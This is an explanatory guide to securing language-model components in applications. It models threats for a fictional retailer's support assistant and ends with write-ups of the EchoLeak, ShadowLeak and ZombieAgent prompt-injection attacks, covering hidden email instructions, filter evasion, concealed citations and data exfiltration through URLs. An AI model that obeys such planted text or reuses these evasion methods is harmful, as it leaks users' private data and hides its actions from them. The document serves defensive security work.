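# Securing AI components inside applications, and exercises for AI incidents

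## AI components in software and what counts as an AI incident

An AI component is a machine-learning model, together with its prompts, stored data and connections, that forms part of a larger application. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces a probable continuation of it. Companies build such models into customer support, search, programming tools and office software. Most of these companies, called deployers, rent the model from a model provider. Many of the risks are familiar from other software, because an AI component also has databases, passwords and network connections. Two risks are less familiar. The text containing a customer's question can also contain instructions to the model, and the component can do serious damage even when nobody has attacked it.

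### From an email to a refund

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats, defines an LLM system as the full set of its software components, including the model, user interfaces, databases, and the modules that process inputs and outputs. A security assessment of the system should cover weaknesses in any of these components.

The running example is a fictional retailer of machine parts. Its support assistant reads customers' emails, retrieves passages from 40,000 manuals and past tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to €200 and sends replies. It handles 1,500 conversations a day. Suppose a customer emails an order number and says the pump seal arrived cracked.

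1. The application assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. At the top stands the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions (be polite, refund damaged goods, never discuss another customer's order). The customer's email goes in below.
2. Software searches the index, the store that holds the manuals and tickets, and pastes the passages that best match the email into the context. This is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The index is often a vector database, which keeps a list of numbers for each passage to represent its meaning, so that a question about a leaking gasket can find a page about seal failure.
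3. The model produces text. In this case the text is a request, in a fixed format, to run the order-lookup tool. A tool is a function outside the model, and the model cannot run it. Ordinary code reads the request, queries the order database with the retailer's own credentials and adds the result to the context.
4. From the longer context the model produces a second request, for a refund of €38. Code compares the amount with the €200 limit, pays, and adds a confirmation.
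5. The model writes a reply and requests the sending tool, which mails it. The conversation becomes a past ticket, and retrieval may fetch it for some other customer next month.

The assistant is an agent because the model chooses which tools to call and in what order. Many agents also have memory, which is text they save in one session and read in later ones, such as a note that a customer owns a particular model of pump.

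The model only outputs text, and ordinary code turns that text into payments and emails, so the €200 limit holds whatever the customer writes. But the limit restricts only the amount. Unless the retailer programs further checks, the code relies on the model's output to determine whether the seal was really cracked and whether the writer is the person who placed the order. One full refund in every conversation would cost the retailer €300,000 a day without breaking the limit.

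Developers can write each connection to a tool by hand or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. When it released the current version in July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that the project's official software packages were getting close to half a billion downloads a month. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles. The host is the application, here the support assistant. It creates a separate client, or connector, for each server, and each server offers some capability, such as access to the order database. According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol, a server can offer data, prompt templates or tools.

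Under this design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the history and enforces consent. In the July version, a tool can pause partway through. The server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The retailer could use this to require confirmation before a large refund. These measures don't separate the text that servers return, because the host gathers it into the model's context, where a line from an old ticket sits next to the system prompt.

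### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection. Most applications query databases in a language called SQL. If a developer builds the query by pasting in whatever the customer typed, a customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number can change what the query does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application gives the database engine a fixed command with a gap in it ("find the order whose number equals ...") and passes the customer's text separately, as a value for the gap. The value can't become part of the command, so if the customer types SQL, the engine looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

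A language model has no separate slot for data, as a parameterised SQL query does. The application converts the system prompt, email, retrieved passages and tool results into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence, from which the model computes a probable next token. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, drew this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He wants developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks.

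Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data. Application frameworks use templates to combine the developer's text with values from outside, but according to *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), the model receives "one flat token stream" and has to infer which parts carry authority. Model providers add role tags, which label each part as system prompt, user message or tool output, and train models to rank them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation and proposed a way to estimate how well a model maintains it from the model's outputs alone.

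However, outputs cannot show whether a model that obeyed the wrong text mistook its source or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the classifier's measure of "this is my reasoning". It scored 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as *user* text. The score depended on how the text sounded, and the tags had hardly any effect.

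That demonstration comes from a single conversation and a fairly small open model, but the pattern recurred in the other models Ye and colleagues examined. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In the same paper, however, ordinary injected commands failed against most models at least 98% of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised what familiar attacks look like, which would help little against an unfamiliar one.

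Could better training close the hole? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint, argue that it cannot close it completely. Imagine a guesser who sees only the model's internal representation of some piece of text and must say whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability

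P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong once in a hundred times, and only at exactly 1 is the guesser never wrong.

Some overlap is certain for single tokens, because the word "refund" enters the model as the same vector whether it appears in the system prompt or in an email. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has changed each vector, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. That assumption is more or less the point in dispute, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues are probably better evidence for it than the theorem is. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed.

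Its exceptions are more useful to a developer. The result does not apply where separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text, where the architecture stops untrusted text from influencing the parts that make control decisions, or where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls are allowed. A deployer who rents a model can hardly rebuild its architecture but can control its tool calls from outside, as the retailer's €200 limit does on a small scale.

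### Definitions of an AI incident

The retailer needs to know which of the failures that get through to treat as incidents. The narrower definition comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership of US agencies and companies under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reproduces this definition, which covers any occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. For the retailer, confidentiality means that a customer's address reaches only people entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody alters manuals, prompts or refund records without permission, and availability means that the assistant works when customers write. Because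 the definition includes imminent harm to any of these, it also covers near misses.

Japan's definition is broader. The AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that society or the organisation tolerates. An assistant that insults customers or recommends a dangerous repair can qualify, even without a security breach. To apply this definition, someone must have set the tolerated level of risk beforehand. If the retailer never decided how many mistaken refunds a month it will accept, its staff can't tell whether a bad month exceeds that level.

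Raunak, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Cihon, of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, propose dividing AI incidents into two categories. *AI under attack* covers adversarial compromise of the system's security properties. Their examples include prompt injection, stolen models and poisoned data, which is false or malicious material planted in what the system learns from or reads. *Misuse or malfunction* covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system "aside from compromise of security properties". Their examples include a criminal using a model to help build a weapon, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. This second category therefore includes malicious acts as well as accidents.

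An accidental leak fits neither category well. If a fault makes the assistant send one customer's address to another customer, there is no adversary, so the case is not AI under attack. But the wording of the other category excludes confidentiality failures. The JCDC's definition would arguably cover the case, because it mentions only a lack of lawful authority, not an attacker. The two categories come from slides for a May 2026 workshop, and NIST listed definitions and taxonomy among the topics it wanted participants to explore, so the gap may well close.

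At the same workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) sorted incidents by whether the AI is the victim, the deceiver or a force-multiplier. The JCDC's definition covers incidents where the AI is the victim but not those where it is the deceiver. If a criminal uses a model to write convincing phishing emails to the retailer's staff, the retailer has a security incident but not an *AI* security incident under that definition.

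How much this matters depends on how many incidents involve an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a finding from In-Q-Tel, a US investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies, that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for the retailer, because the period ended before companies began to connect language models to refunds and mailboxes on any scale, and the count includes only incidents reported in the public media, where a quiet theft of data is less likely to appear than a visible mistake. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that an incident involves an attacker.

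### What the first report leaves open

The AI Safety Institute observes that organisations often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and that only later analysis points to the AI. Three reports to the retailer show that the first message may contain little information about the AI's role.

Different causes can produce the same complaint. Suppose a customer reports that a stranger phoned him about his order and knew where he lives. The stranger may have written an email that manipulated the assistant into looking up someone else's order, which would be AI under attack. Or the stranger may have sent an innocent enquiry, received a reply that included details retrieved from the customer's old ticket, and phoned to point out the mistake.

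On Monday the finance team finds 60 refunds of just under €200 each from the weekend, when it usually sees ten. The cause could be emails with hidden instructions, a developer's edit on Friday that made the system prompt more generous about late deliveries, or a group of customers who lied about broken parts to an assistant that worked as designed. The injected emails fall under the JCDC's definition. The prompt edit hardly does, since the developer was authorized to make it, but it may count as an incident under the Japanese definition if the loss of up to €12,000 is more than the retailer tolerates. The customers who lied committed ordinary refund fraud, which may not need an AI category.

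A workshop reports that a pump burst after the assistant gave it a pressure limit twice the correct one. The model may have made the number up, the index may hold an outdated manual, or someone outside the company may have altered the manual before it entered the index. Only the altered manual would be an attack. The AI Safety Institute's analysis of retrieval systems notes that staff who can see only inputs and outputs cannot tell contaminated data from a faulty outside service or a hallucination. The retailer can narrow down the cause only if the application recorded which passages it placed in the context that day and kept the versions of the manuals it used. Even with good records, the search can be slow. Brennen estimates that finding the cause of an AI failure can take up to weeks, and so wants every system to have a plan, written before deployment, for what to do with it in the meantime.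 For the retailer, that means deciding whether the assistant should keep answering questions about pressure while the cause is still unknown.

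## How to map data and prompt flows and find the weak points

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong in a system and where, ideally before it goes live. Most methods start from a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's parts and the data that pass between them. For an application with a language model, the diagram also has to show the path of any text that ends up in the model's context, since any of it may work as an instruction. The retailer can also use the diagram to work out which records it would need to trace the cause of a burst pump or a bad weekend of refunds.

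### The procedure, applied to the support assistant

1. List the assets, the things the retailer would mind losing. Here they are customers' addresses and order histories, the money that refunds can pay out, the accuracy of the manuals, the system prompt, and the passwords and keys that the tools use.
2. Draw the data-flow diagram. It has external entities (customers, the model provider), processes (the code that assembles the context), data stores (the index, the order database) and the flows between them.
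3. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data pass between parts that the retailer trusts to different degrees. A customer's email crosses one when it enters the context. Model output crosses another when code turns it into a refund.
4. Record who can write to each source, including people who can write to it only indirectly.
5. Record which identity each tool call uses, and what that identity may do.
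6. List the threats to each part and each flow.
7. Rank them.

In step 2 the retailer has to decide what kind of diagram element the model is, because that choice affects which threats it finds. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a health assistant with five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. They drew the model as a process because they had downloaded it and ran it on their own machines. They write that they would have drawn it as an external entity, with impersonation and missing accountability as the main threats, if they had called it over a provider's interface. The retailer rents its model, so by that rule it would draw the model as an external entity and would find prompt injection only by examining the data flows. It does better to draw the provider as an external entity and the code that assembles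 the context, calls the model and reads the output as a separate process.

Nagaraja and Bahsi marked eight trust boundaries. They treated every flow across a boundary as suspect and generally did not directly analyze the components inside. This shortcut misses the risk in the retailer's past tickets, which sit in a database on the retailer's own network but contain a lot of text written by customers. Step 4 is meant to catch such cases.

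OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the reason for step 5, which is that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so a security team has to verify whom the agent is acting for. The assistant's order-lookup tool, for example, logs in with an account that can read every order, so the database cannot check whether a lookup is for the customer who placed the order.

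The table below shows the assistant's flows after step 5, assuming the retailer also lets it save short notes about customers. Those notes are its memory.

| Flow | Who can write the text | Identity used | What the flow contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email to context | Anyone with an email address | None verified; a sender's address can be forged | Untrusted text |
| Manuals to context, through the index | Technicians; manufacturers that supply files | Search account | Untrusted text, where a file came from outside |
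| Past tickets to context, through the index | Every earlier customer; the assistant | Search account that can read all tickets | Untrusted text and private data |
| Saved notes to context | The assistant, repeating what customers wrote | Assistant's own account | Untrusted text and private data |
| Order database to context | The order system; customers, in the delivery-instructions field | Shared account that can read every order | Private data and a little untrusted text |
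| Context to model provider | Everyone above | The retailer's API key | Private data leaves for a contractor |
| Model output to refund tool | The model | Shared account that can refund any order up to €200 | A payment |
| Model output to reply tool | The model | Support mailbox | A way out of the company |
| All of the above to logs | Everyone above | Logging account | A second copy of the private data |

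All five sources that feed the context contain some text that an outsider could have written. Only the system prompt is free of it.

### STRIDE, category by category

The usual checklist for step 6 is STRIDE, which developers have used for more than 25 years. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Not every threat applies to every element. Nagaraja and Bahsi check external entities only for spoofing and repudiation, data stores for everything except spoofing and elevation of privilege, and processes for all six.

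Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. A stranger who forges a customer's email address may get the assistant to treat him as that customer. An attacker can also impersonate one of the retailer's suppliers, such as the model provider. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe an attacker who redirects network traffic to a fake endpoint, which then answers in the provider's place.

Tampering is unauthorised change. An altered manual belongs here, and so does most prompt injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection in two places on their diagram, on the flow from the user to the web application and in the model itself. The two findings lead to different work. Security staff can filter the incoming text, while data scientists can train the model to reject improper prompts, and the two teams often don't talk to each other. (A retailer that rents its model can do only the filtering, and has to hope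 that the provider does the training.)

In ordinary software, repudiation means that someone does something and later denies it, and nobody can prove otherwise. For an AI component, repudiation is mostly a logging problem. Moia and colleagues treat missing logs as a significant risk, though not a threat in themselves, because without logs, an attack that steals data but leaves the service running may go unnoticed. A log entry that records only a €38 refund by "support assistant" doesn't show whose email led to the refund or which old ticket was in the context.

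Information disclosure includes replies that contain another customer's address or data that the model memorised in training. The second matters less to a retailer that has not trained any models.

A denial-of-service attack can work by running up the victim's bill. Providers of rented models generally charge by the token, so a flood of very long emails costs the retailer money well before it slows anything down. Moia and colleagues list a related threat, token wasting, in which an attacker uses up a paid service in the victim's name.

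Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one should not have. A customer whose email steers the assistant gains the assistant's access to the order database. The National Cyber Security Centre calls such an assistant a "confusable deputy".

Under STRIDE, one injected email can count as tampering, elevation of privilege and information disclosure at once. This overlap does no harm as long as somebody writes the threat down, though it makes counts of threats per category fairly meaningless. A worse problem is that STRIDE categorizes what an adversary could do, so a pressure limit that the model made up has no obvious place in it.

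### PHANTOM-B, the OWASP lists and ATLAS

In July, Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modelling, proposed a companion to STRIDE. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) lists eight threats: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. These apply only to the parts of a diagram that contain a language model, while STRIDE still applies to the whole diagram. Shostack intends the list to help people find specific threats, not classify them. He leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats.

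Several of the eight cover problems in the assistant that a STRIDE analysis would probably miss. Anthropomorphization is treating the model as a person. The retailer's system prompt tells the model never to discuss another customer's order, and a developer may think that is enough because an employee would obey such a rule. Shostack speculates that naming a forbidden thing might even make it more likely. Non-explainability matters when the finance team asks why 60 refunds went out over a weekend. If someone asks the model, it will give a plausible account that may not match what happened. Over-reliance is accepting the model's results because that is easier than checking them, which is roughly what happened when the model was allowed to decide that a pump seal was cracked.

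OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes a list of ten leading threats to applications built on language models. The entries are more detailed than PHANTOM-B's. One of them, excessive agency, covers components with more power in the surrounding system than is safe, and it fits the refund account well. Shostack complains that the entries overlap with each other and with older lists. For example, leaks of sensitive information and leaks of the system prompt have separate entries, but both are cases of STRIDE's information disclosure.

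The numbering also changes between editions. In the edition that Nagaraja and Bahsi used, LLM02 was insecure output handling, which means passing model output to other software without checking it. In the 2025 edition, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure, so a bug report that cites "LLM02" without the year is ambiguous.

ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning the purpose of each step in an attack, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) reports 14 tactics and 58 techniques as of April 2025, six of them specific to language models. Working from a 2024 version, Nagaraja and Bahsi found nothing in ATLAS that corresponded to excessive agency, over-reliance or insecure output handling. *ThreMoLIA* matches insecure output handling to the technique of extracting a system prompt, so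 translating between the lists is partly a matter of judgement.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compared what the frameworks cover. They rated ATLAS as not covering systems with several agents or tools, and OWASP's lists, which now include a separate top ten for agentic applications, as covering them partly. In their view, neither deals with harmful content. They also rated Cisco's own framework, giving it full marks on all seven dimensions, so the comparison is not independent. Shostack's comparison has the same weakness, since he rates his own method, PHANTOM-B, as easy to learn and use and ATLAS as hard on both counts. His paper reports no trial of either.

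| Method | What it finds | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Forged senders, altered records, missing logs and borrowed access, anywhere in the system | False statements; decisions nobody can explain | First, on the whole diagram |
| PHANTOM-B | Failures of the model that need no attacker; misplaced trust in it | Most of what lies outside the model; detail; defences | Second, on the part with the model |
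| OWASP lists | Common faults in such applications, in detail | Faults peculiar to one business; harmful content | When reviewing a design; the agentic list once the component calls tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | The steps an attacker takes, in sequence | Accidents; excessive access that nobody has yet abused | When planning attacks for a test, or describing an incident afterwards |

A small team could reasonably start with STRIDE and PHANTOM-B, then check the current OWASP lists for anything it missed. It can leave ATLAS until someone is planning a red-team test.

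### Ranking the threats

Moia and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to determine which of these threats are severe. They removed duplicates from 2,217 search results, selected 156 works on specific attacks and defences, and added 42 by following citations, for a total of 198. For each threat, they wrote a scenario in which the system was vulnerable to it and scored the scenario using two standard methods.

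The first method, version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns eight choices, such as whether the attacker needs an account, into a score of up to 10. The second, OWASP's Risk Rating, scores eight likelihood factors and four technical impact factors from 0 to 9. Moia and colleagues multiplied the average likelihood score by the average impact score to get a number of up to 81, which they printed beside OWASP's severity label.

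CVSS and OWASP's method often give different severity ratings. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method, but none were under CVSS. Making a model run an attacker's code scored 8.3 (high) under CVSS and 60.8 (critical) under OWASP. Token wasting scored 6.9 (medium) under CVSS and 40.5 (critical) under OWASP. Stealing users' data through prompt injection scored only 3.1 (low) under CVSS but was rated high under OWASP.

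That 3.1 seems low for what may be the retailer's worst fear. It comes from an invented scenario in which a user has to do something before the attack works and the loss of confidentiality is low. Neither is true of the assistant, which reads emails without anyone's help and can open every order. With "no user interaction" and a high loss of confidentiality, the CVSS formula gives 5.9, which is medium. Moia and colleagues call their scores references rather than exact measurements, and they left out business impact because it varies from one company to another.

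So the retailer has to add its own figures. If one conversation in 1,000 ended in a false refund of the full €200, the retailer would lose €300 a day, or about €110,000 a year. A leaked address costs nothing on the day but may create legal duties. A wrong pressure limit may be rarer than either but could injure someone, which is a good reason to rank it first even if a formula doesn't.

### The three-condition test and the Rule of Two

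Some threats are hard to see when one looks at flows singly. Reading emails is harmless if the assistant can do nothing else, and so is looking up orders. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a quick test for the combinations that allow data theft. An agent is open to it if it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
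- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An agent can meet the third condition without a tool for sending messages. Willison points out that any web request is enough, including one that loads an image, and so is a link for the user to click, because the web address can contain the stolen data. Connecting tools through MCP makes it likely that all three conditions are met, since users pick servers from different sources and nobody may have checked what those servers can do together. In one case he describes, a single server for the code-hosting site GitHub met all three.

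Filters that try to recognise attacks don't count as protection in the test. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts with an imaginary bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, then generalizes to a rule for agents. As reposted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The properties are (A) processing untrustworthy inputs, (B) having access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing state *or* communicating externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a payment record. An agent that needs all three properties should run under supervision, such as human approval,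 according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The words "changing state" make the difference for the retailer. Suppose a stranger's email gets the assistant to look up someone else's order and put the address in its reply. That path, from the email through the order database to the reply tool, fails both tests. The path through past tickets also fails both, even when the current customer is honest, because an earlier customer may have planted text in a ticket that makes the reply load an image from a server that earlier customer controls.

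Now suppose an email persuades the assistant to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. Nobody has stolen any data. The retailer could take away the reply tool altogether, so that the assistant passes Willison's test, and the money would still go. Under Meta's rule the path fails, because the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to a sensitive system and changes a payment record. An attack of this kind is an attack on integrity, and it needs no outward channel. (The refund tool may turn out to be an outward channel as well, if the model writes the payment reference that appears on the customer's bank statement.)

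Taking away one condition at a time shows how much each change would achieve.

| Change | A customer's address reaches a stranger | False refund | Wrong pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code restricts orders, tickets and notes to those of a verified sender | Mostly prevented; a planted manual could still leak the current customer's own details through a link | Still possible | Still possible |
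| Customers choose from menus and write no free text | Still possible through text planted in old tickets, notes or manuals | Email injection prevented; lying about damage still works | Still possible |
| Staff check and send every reply | Possible if staff miss it | Still possible | Possible if staff miss it |
| Staff approve every refund | Still possible | Possible if staff miss it | Still possible |

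No single change protects all three columns. The second change also removes most of the reason for having a language model, since the assistant exists to read what customers write. The retailer would probably combine the first and last changes and protect technical advice some other way.

The Rule of Two also has gaps. Meta's diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. For example, a smaller assistant that only answers technical questions from the manuals would fall in a "Safe" area because it reads outside files and sends replies but has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Someone who altered a manual could still use it to send customers a dangerous pressure limit. If a pump burst as a result, that might well count as one of the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection, which the rule aims to avoid.

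Counting by session can also mislead. If a customer's email leads the assistant to save a note on Monday, the untrusted text is back in the context on Thursday, in a session that might otherwise contain only a message from the retailer's own staff. An assistant with memory, or with past tickets in its index, has property A in nearly every session.

### How maps go wrong

Maps often leave out logs and memory, because neither seems to be part of answering a customer. Both hold private data, and memory also feeds text back into the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi included a store for logs, and another for prompts and intermediate results that later steps read again. They also asked what an attacker could do by altering or deleting the contents of the second store. The retailer should ask the same about its saved notes.

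A second mistake is to trust what the model produces. Nagaraja and Bahsi marked the model's inputs and outputs as a possible attack surface but left over-reliance out of their study because they assumed the outputs were trustworthy. They kept insecure output handling, so their method would find a malicious script in an answer to a patient, but not a wrong dose in plain English. On the retailer's map, the same assumption would hide the wrong pressure limit and the refund request that stays under €200 and involves no broken component. The arrow from the model to each tool should therefore carry the same mark as the arrow from the customer's email.

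Most diagrams don't show shared credentials, because an arrow from the assistant to the order database looks the same whether the account behind it can read one order or all of them. If the lookup and refund tools also share a password, anyone who steals it from one tool can use the other. The identities column in the flow table is the easiest way to record which account each flow uses.

Even a good map goes out of date. Say the retailer decides that staff will send every reply, so the assistant can't send anything outside the company itself. A month later, a developer connects an MCP server for tracking parcels, which passes the model's free-text query to a courier's website. None of the map's existing arrows has changed, but the assistant can now send text to an outside server, and the courier's delivery notes are a new source of untrusted content. If the courier doesn't properly restrict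 who can read its site's query logs, the path in the first column of the table of changes is open again.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden propose ThreMoLIA, a tool that would retrieve design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models and have a language model write a new threat model from them. When a developer adds a component, the tool would regenerate the threat model for people to review at their next session. A separate part would check the output and give it a "health score".

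Their evidence so far is thin. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, by now a very old model, a description of one simple application and a vague request for a threat model. Its output referred to the OWASP list and ATLAS, and included questions about whether to cover the whole system or a single component and which framework to follow. They found this encouraging but did not measure whether the model identified the right threats. There is no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model, so they plan to build one and then compare the tool with their industrial partner's current practice.

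Newer models would surely write a fuller answer, but not necessarily a better map. Shostack recalls a student on one of his courses who judged a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had discussed why they matter. A simpler safeguard for the retailer is a rule that no developer connects a tool until somebody has added its row to the flow table and rerun both tests.

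## Attacks through text the component reads

An attacker can steer the model through any of the five sources that feed the support assistant's context. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never types into the application. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line asking for an interview, and the model treats it as an instruction.

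He dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) is about compromising real applications through indirect prompt injection, and newer work such as *AgentRedBench* (2026) still cites it. Researchers have since used indirect injection to get private data out of assistants made by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

### The five stages of an attack

Suppose somebody wants the home address of one of the retailer's customers. The attack has to get through five stages.

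1. Planting. The attacker writes text where the assistant will read it. An email to the support address is enough.
2. Trigger. Something makes the application put that text into the context. A new email does so at once. Text in an old ticket has to wait until a later customer's question resembles it, which may take months.
3. Hijacking. The model's output begins to follow the attacker's text instead of the system prompt or the customer's question.
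4. Access. The application carries out the model's requests with the assistant's own permissions. Here, the order-lookup account can read every order.
5. Exit. The data reach the attacker, in this case through the reply tool. Some attacks have another effect at this point, such as a false refund or, with the recruiting tool, an undeserved interview.

A defender can break the chain at any stage. The repairs that companies have made public mostly concern the exit.

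Reports often call these attacks "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link. In most of the cases below, the victim still triggers the attack by asking an assistant an ordinary question, with no way of knowing that the question is dangerous. The retailer's assistant is more exposed because it reads every incoming email without anyone asking it to.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

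Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using information retrieved from their organisation's mail, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but an outsider could attack it just by sending an employee an email. Itay Ravia (2025) describes how his team at Aim Security built the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

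The planted email had to get past a filter and then be retrieved. Microsoft ran classifiers over incoming content to catch injected prompts. Ravia's team evaded them by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Retrieval would fetch the email only if its text matched an employee's question, so the team wrote one long email with passages on many everyday subjects, such as onboarding and leave. An employee who asked Copilot about one of these subjects could trigger the attack.

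The model then followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive item in its context, which could come from the chat history or any file Copilot had fetched. According to the team's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot's permission model gives users access only to their own files. That check worked as designed but did not stop the attack, because the context held both the employee's files and the stranger's email. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

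Microsoft had several safeguards to stop data from leaving through Copilot's answers. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple formatting language it uses, and missed a rarer one. The rarer notation also worked for images, which a browser loads without a click. The page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, didn't include the attacker's server. But it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

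Copilot normally cites the messages it has used. The email included a request not to mention it, and Copilot left it out, so the employee saw no sign that the email had caused the problem.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both records describe a leak that an attacker can cause over the network with no privileges and no user interaction, so the gap is another reason to treat such scores as rough. Microsoft repaired its hosted service and said it knew of no exploitation against customers. Ravia doesn't say what the repair changed.

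He considers EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These views are compatible, because hiding data in a web address was an old trick by 2025, but earlier attacks generally needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could extract only a narrow range of data.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

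ChatGPT's Deep Research agent browses the web and can read a user's Gmail if the user connects the account. Researchers at the security firm Radware found that a single email could make the agent leak data from the inbox. They hid instructions in the email, using white text on a white background or a tiny font, so that a person who opened it would not notice them. When the user asked the agent to do any ordinary task with the inbox, it read the email along with the others, collected the data specified in the hidden text, and opened a web address on the attacker's server with the data added to the end.

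Radware's *ShadowLeak* stresses that this last request came from OpenAI's servers, so the company's own defences had nothing to inspect. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the request, so a company that monitored its network had some chance of recording it. Radware also points out in its summary that the agent could leak data from any source connected to ChatGPT, not only Gmail.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that after OpenAI's fix, ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as it found them and refused to add anything to them, even when a user told it to. The fix was meant to stop the agent from sending data out by writing it into an address.

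Zvika Babo of Radware got round this with an attack he called ZombieAgent. His email contained ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent spelled out the stolen text by opening them one after another, and the attacker could read it from the order of the visits in the server's log. The agent never altered an address, so it kept to OpenAI's rule.

A little arithmetic shows why a ban on editing addresses was never going to be enough. If an agent can choose one address from a list of N, each visit can carry

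log₂ N bits

of information. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, N is 37, so a visit carries about 5.2 bits, and a six-digit login code takes six visits. Even a list with a single address leaks something, since the agent can either open it or not.

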